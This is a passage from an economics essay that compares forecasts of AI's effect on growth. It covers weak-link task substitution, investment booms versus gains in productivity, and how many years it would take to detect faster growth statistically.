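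They then project that if automation continues as in the past, growth in US income per person will rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 will be 13% above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth will approach 10% by 2040 and income will become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In slides for a later version, growth in the fast case reaches 13% (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

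| Forecast | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Cuts costs on a limited set of tasks | TFP up by at most 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same, with larger inputs to the formula | TFP growth up by 0.7 points a year |
| Korinek and Suh, harder tasks always remain | Automates without ever finishing | Growth near the past century's pace |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Automates everything within 20 years | Collapse in wages, possible takeoff in output |
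| Jones and Tonetti, past trend | Continues past automation | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers everywhere | Improves all machines as fast as computers | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Replaces labor broadly | Growth above 30% a year, with about even odds by 2100 |

Much of the range in estimates comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that high estimates usually assume AGI and low ones do not. The economists who made the low estimates also considered only models that existed at the time, such as GPT-4. Acemoglu's figure is thus reasonable for a fixed set of abilities but a poor forecast for a decade in which those abilities keep growing.

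### How much do the remaining tasks hold output back?

Jones and Tonetti attribute slow growth to what they call weak links. If a business needs all its tasks done, doing unlimited amounts of some cannot make up for a shortage of others. The elasticity of substitution, written ε below, measures how easily one task can replace another. When ε is below one, output stays finite even if AI makes some tasks free and unlimited.

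Their example is software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP once, by about 2%. If cognitive work worth a third of GDP became unlimited and free, GDP would rise by 18% to 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay also gives a figure of 19%, but for AI replacing half of all inputs. A lower elasticity of 0.2 would explain why the larger share produces the same gain.

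Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same kind of production function, yet find that automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold. The gap has two causes. They use a higher elasticity, 0.5, and they let the people and machines that AI frees move to the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti's one-time calculation keeps everyone else where they are. With s for the share of tasks that become free, the two formulas are:

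```
Others stay put:      output × [1 / (1 – s)]^(ε / (1 – ε))
Freed workers move:   output × [1 / (1 – s)]^(1 / (1 – ε))
```

| Share of tasks automated | ε = 0.3, others stay put | ε = 0.3, freed workers move | ε = 0.5, others stay put | ε = 0.5, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.78 times | 1.50 times | 2.25 times |
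| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Over 20 years, workers would probably move to other jobs, though an accountant may not make a good electrician. The 19% estimate is therefore too low for the long run, even if Jones and Tonetti have the right elasticity. If the freed workers all moved, automating a third of the economy over 20 years would add 2.9 percentage points to annual growth instead of 0.9.

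Jones and Tonetti have the better case on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu take theirs from studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital, with estimates ranging from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates also reflect automation, because firms respond to high wages by giving machines more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. The hundredfold gain also assumes unlimited AI labor, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labor force.

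### The replies

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects mainly to the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% that year in the fast case of Jones's model. Energy or materials might then limit growth, but human labor would not, and the low elasticity between human and automated tasks would no longer matter much. The reply is coherent but depends almost entirely on the robot forecast. The post supports that forecast partly by extending a trend in computer tasks to physical ones, which is a large step.

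Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that discoveries in the model improve productivity across all tasks, even though inventors have the strongest incentive to work on whatever is holding production back. The model also doesn't separately represent AI systems that improve AI, or include digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

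Jones and Tonetti answer the claim that this time is different with historical examples. Computing power on an ordinary desk has grown about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, making many research tasks easier, yet US income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. Self-driving cars still had limited use two decades after the races that showed they could work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, and growth still accelerates only slowly because people remain necessary for a shrinking but essential set of tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys work on AI and research, reports a similar argument from Benjamin Jones that the research steps hardest to improve limit how much AI can speed up the rest.

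The weakest part of the evidence is the measurement of past automation, which relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the private business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The long-run forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the strength of the feedback. In the past-trend case, that strength is 0.95 on a scale where 1 means explosive growth, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year. At 0.90, it would be 9%. The forecast of a slow start is more robust. Growth over the next 75 years in the past-trend case is almost the same whether or not the last 3% of tasks ever become automatable.

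Regulation could also keep people in jobs that AI could do. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the gains from evading it would be so large. They note that Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the industrial revolution, but smugglers carried both abroad until the government gave up in the 1840s. However, this example is about the spread of technology between countries. Rules that only a licensed person may teach a class or sign a prescription are easier to enforce, and they could preserve a weak link.

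The dispute therefore depends mostly on physical and personal work, such as nursing, wiring old buildings, and running a kindergarten. Forecasters can infer little from faster progress in software about when those tasks will stop limiting output.

### An investment boom or higher productivity?

Building data centers raises GDP before anyone uses them. Suppose an economy of $1,000 billion spends $10 billion on AI equipment, raises that to $20 billion the next year and $30 billion the year after, and then keeps it at $30 billion. All other spending grows by 2% a year, and none of the equipment is imported. GDP grows by 3.0% and 2.9% in the two years when AI investment is rising, then by 1.9% when it levels off. Growth depends on the increase in investment, so a boom can add about a percentage point for two years and then nothing, even though spending remains at three times its old level.

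If the country imports the equipment, its GDP rises by less, because statisticians subtract imports. Imports worth 60% of the additional spending would cut the boost from about one percentage point to 0.4. A forecaster who counts the investment but not the imports will overstate how much the investment adds to the country's growth. The imported equipment counts toward the exporting countries' GDP, so world GDP still includes all of the spending.

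A rise in productivity would show up differently in the data. Growth would stay high after investment stopped rising, TFP would grow faster than in the past, and firms that use AI would gain as well as those that make chips or build data centers. None of these signs is decisive alone. TFP can also rise when idle factories reopen, and firms may have to pay to reorganize their work around AI before they gain from it.

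The record so far looks more like an investment boom. In the US figures for 2025 cited earlier, capital spending drove growth in output per hour while TFP growth slowed. The IMF expects world growth to slow in 2026 despite the boom in AI investment. These figures show no acceleration in total output or measured productivity, though growth might have been lower still without AI investment.

AI's abilities have meanwhile improved quickly. O'Neill and colleagues estimated from 2019–25 data that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software-related tasks. In March 2025, models succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting about an hour, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. On METR's coding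 and optimization tasks, which are relevant to AI research, models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it rises tenfold in a year. This does not mean research effort rises tenfold, because running experiments and choosing problems also take time and money. Even a jump in research effort would take years to raise output. The test results are therefore weak evidence that the economy is speeding up, and the absence of faster growth is weak evidence against a speed-up in research. Software is also too small a part of GDP for a change there to show clearly in overall growth. If its price fell to zero over five years and GDP rose by 2% as a result, growth would be 0.4 percentage points higher each year, which a mild recession could easily hide.

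### How many years would a one-point rise take to show?

MIT puts US productivity growth at about 2% a year since 1947. Suppose AI raises it to 3%. Actual growth varies from year to year, and a forecaster has to decide when a run of good years is more than luck. A reasonable standard is a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects a real rise 80% of the time. If each year's fluctuation is independent of the last and follows a bell curve, the number of years needed is:

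```
Years = (2.49 × typical yearly fluctuation / rise in growth)²
```

The typical fluctuation is the standard deviation of yearly growth, and 2.49 is the sum of 1.64, which controls false alarms, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection (the terms are rounded). For an illustrative fluctuation of 1.5 points, the formula gives (2.49 × 1.5)², or 14 years. It assumes the old rate is known exactly, but forecasters estimate that rate from past years, which adds uncertainty and lengthens the wait.

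| Typical yearly fluctuation | Old rate known exactly | Old rate from 50 past years | Old rate from 20 past years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 7 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| 1.5 points | 14 years | 20 years | 46 years |
| 2.0 points | 25 years | 49 years | Never |

"Never" means that 20 years of past data leave the old growth rate too uncertain for any amount of new data to meet the standard. A longer baseline helps only if the normal growth rate was the same throughout, but US output per hour grew much more slowly in the 2010s than in 2000–07.

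Acceleration in world TFP is no easier to detect. Yearly TFP growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points in The Conference Board's figures for 2020–25, partly because of the pandemic. With that much variation, a one-point rise in the growth rate would take 11 years to establish, even if the old rate were known exactly.

A test on three years of data would detect a real one-point rise in growth only about three times in ten. With a fluctuation of 1.5 points, average growth over those years would have to be 1.4 points above normal to pass. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. If the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.3, the test needs about 26 years of data instead of 14.

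Larger accelerations can be detected much sooner, because the number of years needed falls with the square of the rise in growth. If the old growth rate is known and growth fluctuates by 1.5 points, a two-point rise takes four years to detect, a three-point rise takes two, and a five-point rise takes one. Forecasters would notice explosive growth almost at once, but the modest acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's past-trend case could go on for decades before they could confirm it from national totals.

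Comparing industries could reveal an acceleration sooner. A recession hits both early and late adopters of AI, so the difference between their growth rates may fluctuate less than either rate alone. If that difference typically varied by half a percentage point a year, a one-point advantage for early adopters would be detectable in two years. Early adopters may already have been growing faster, though, and the comparison would have to account for that.
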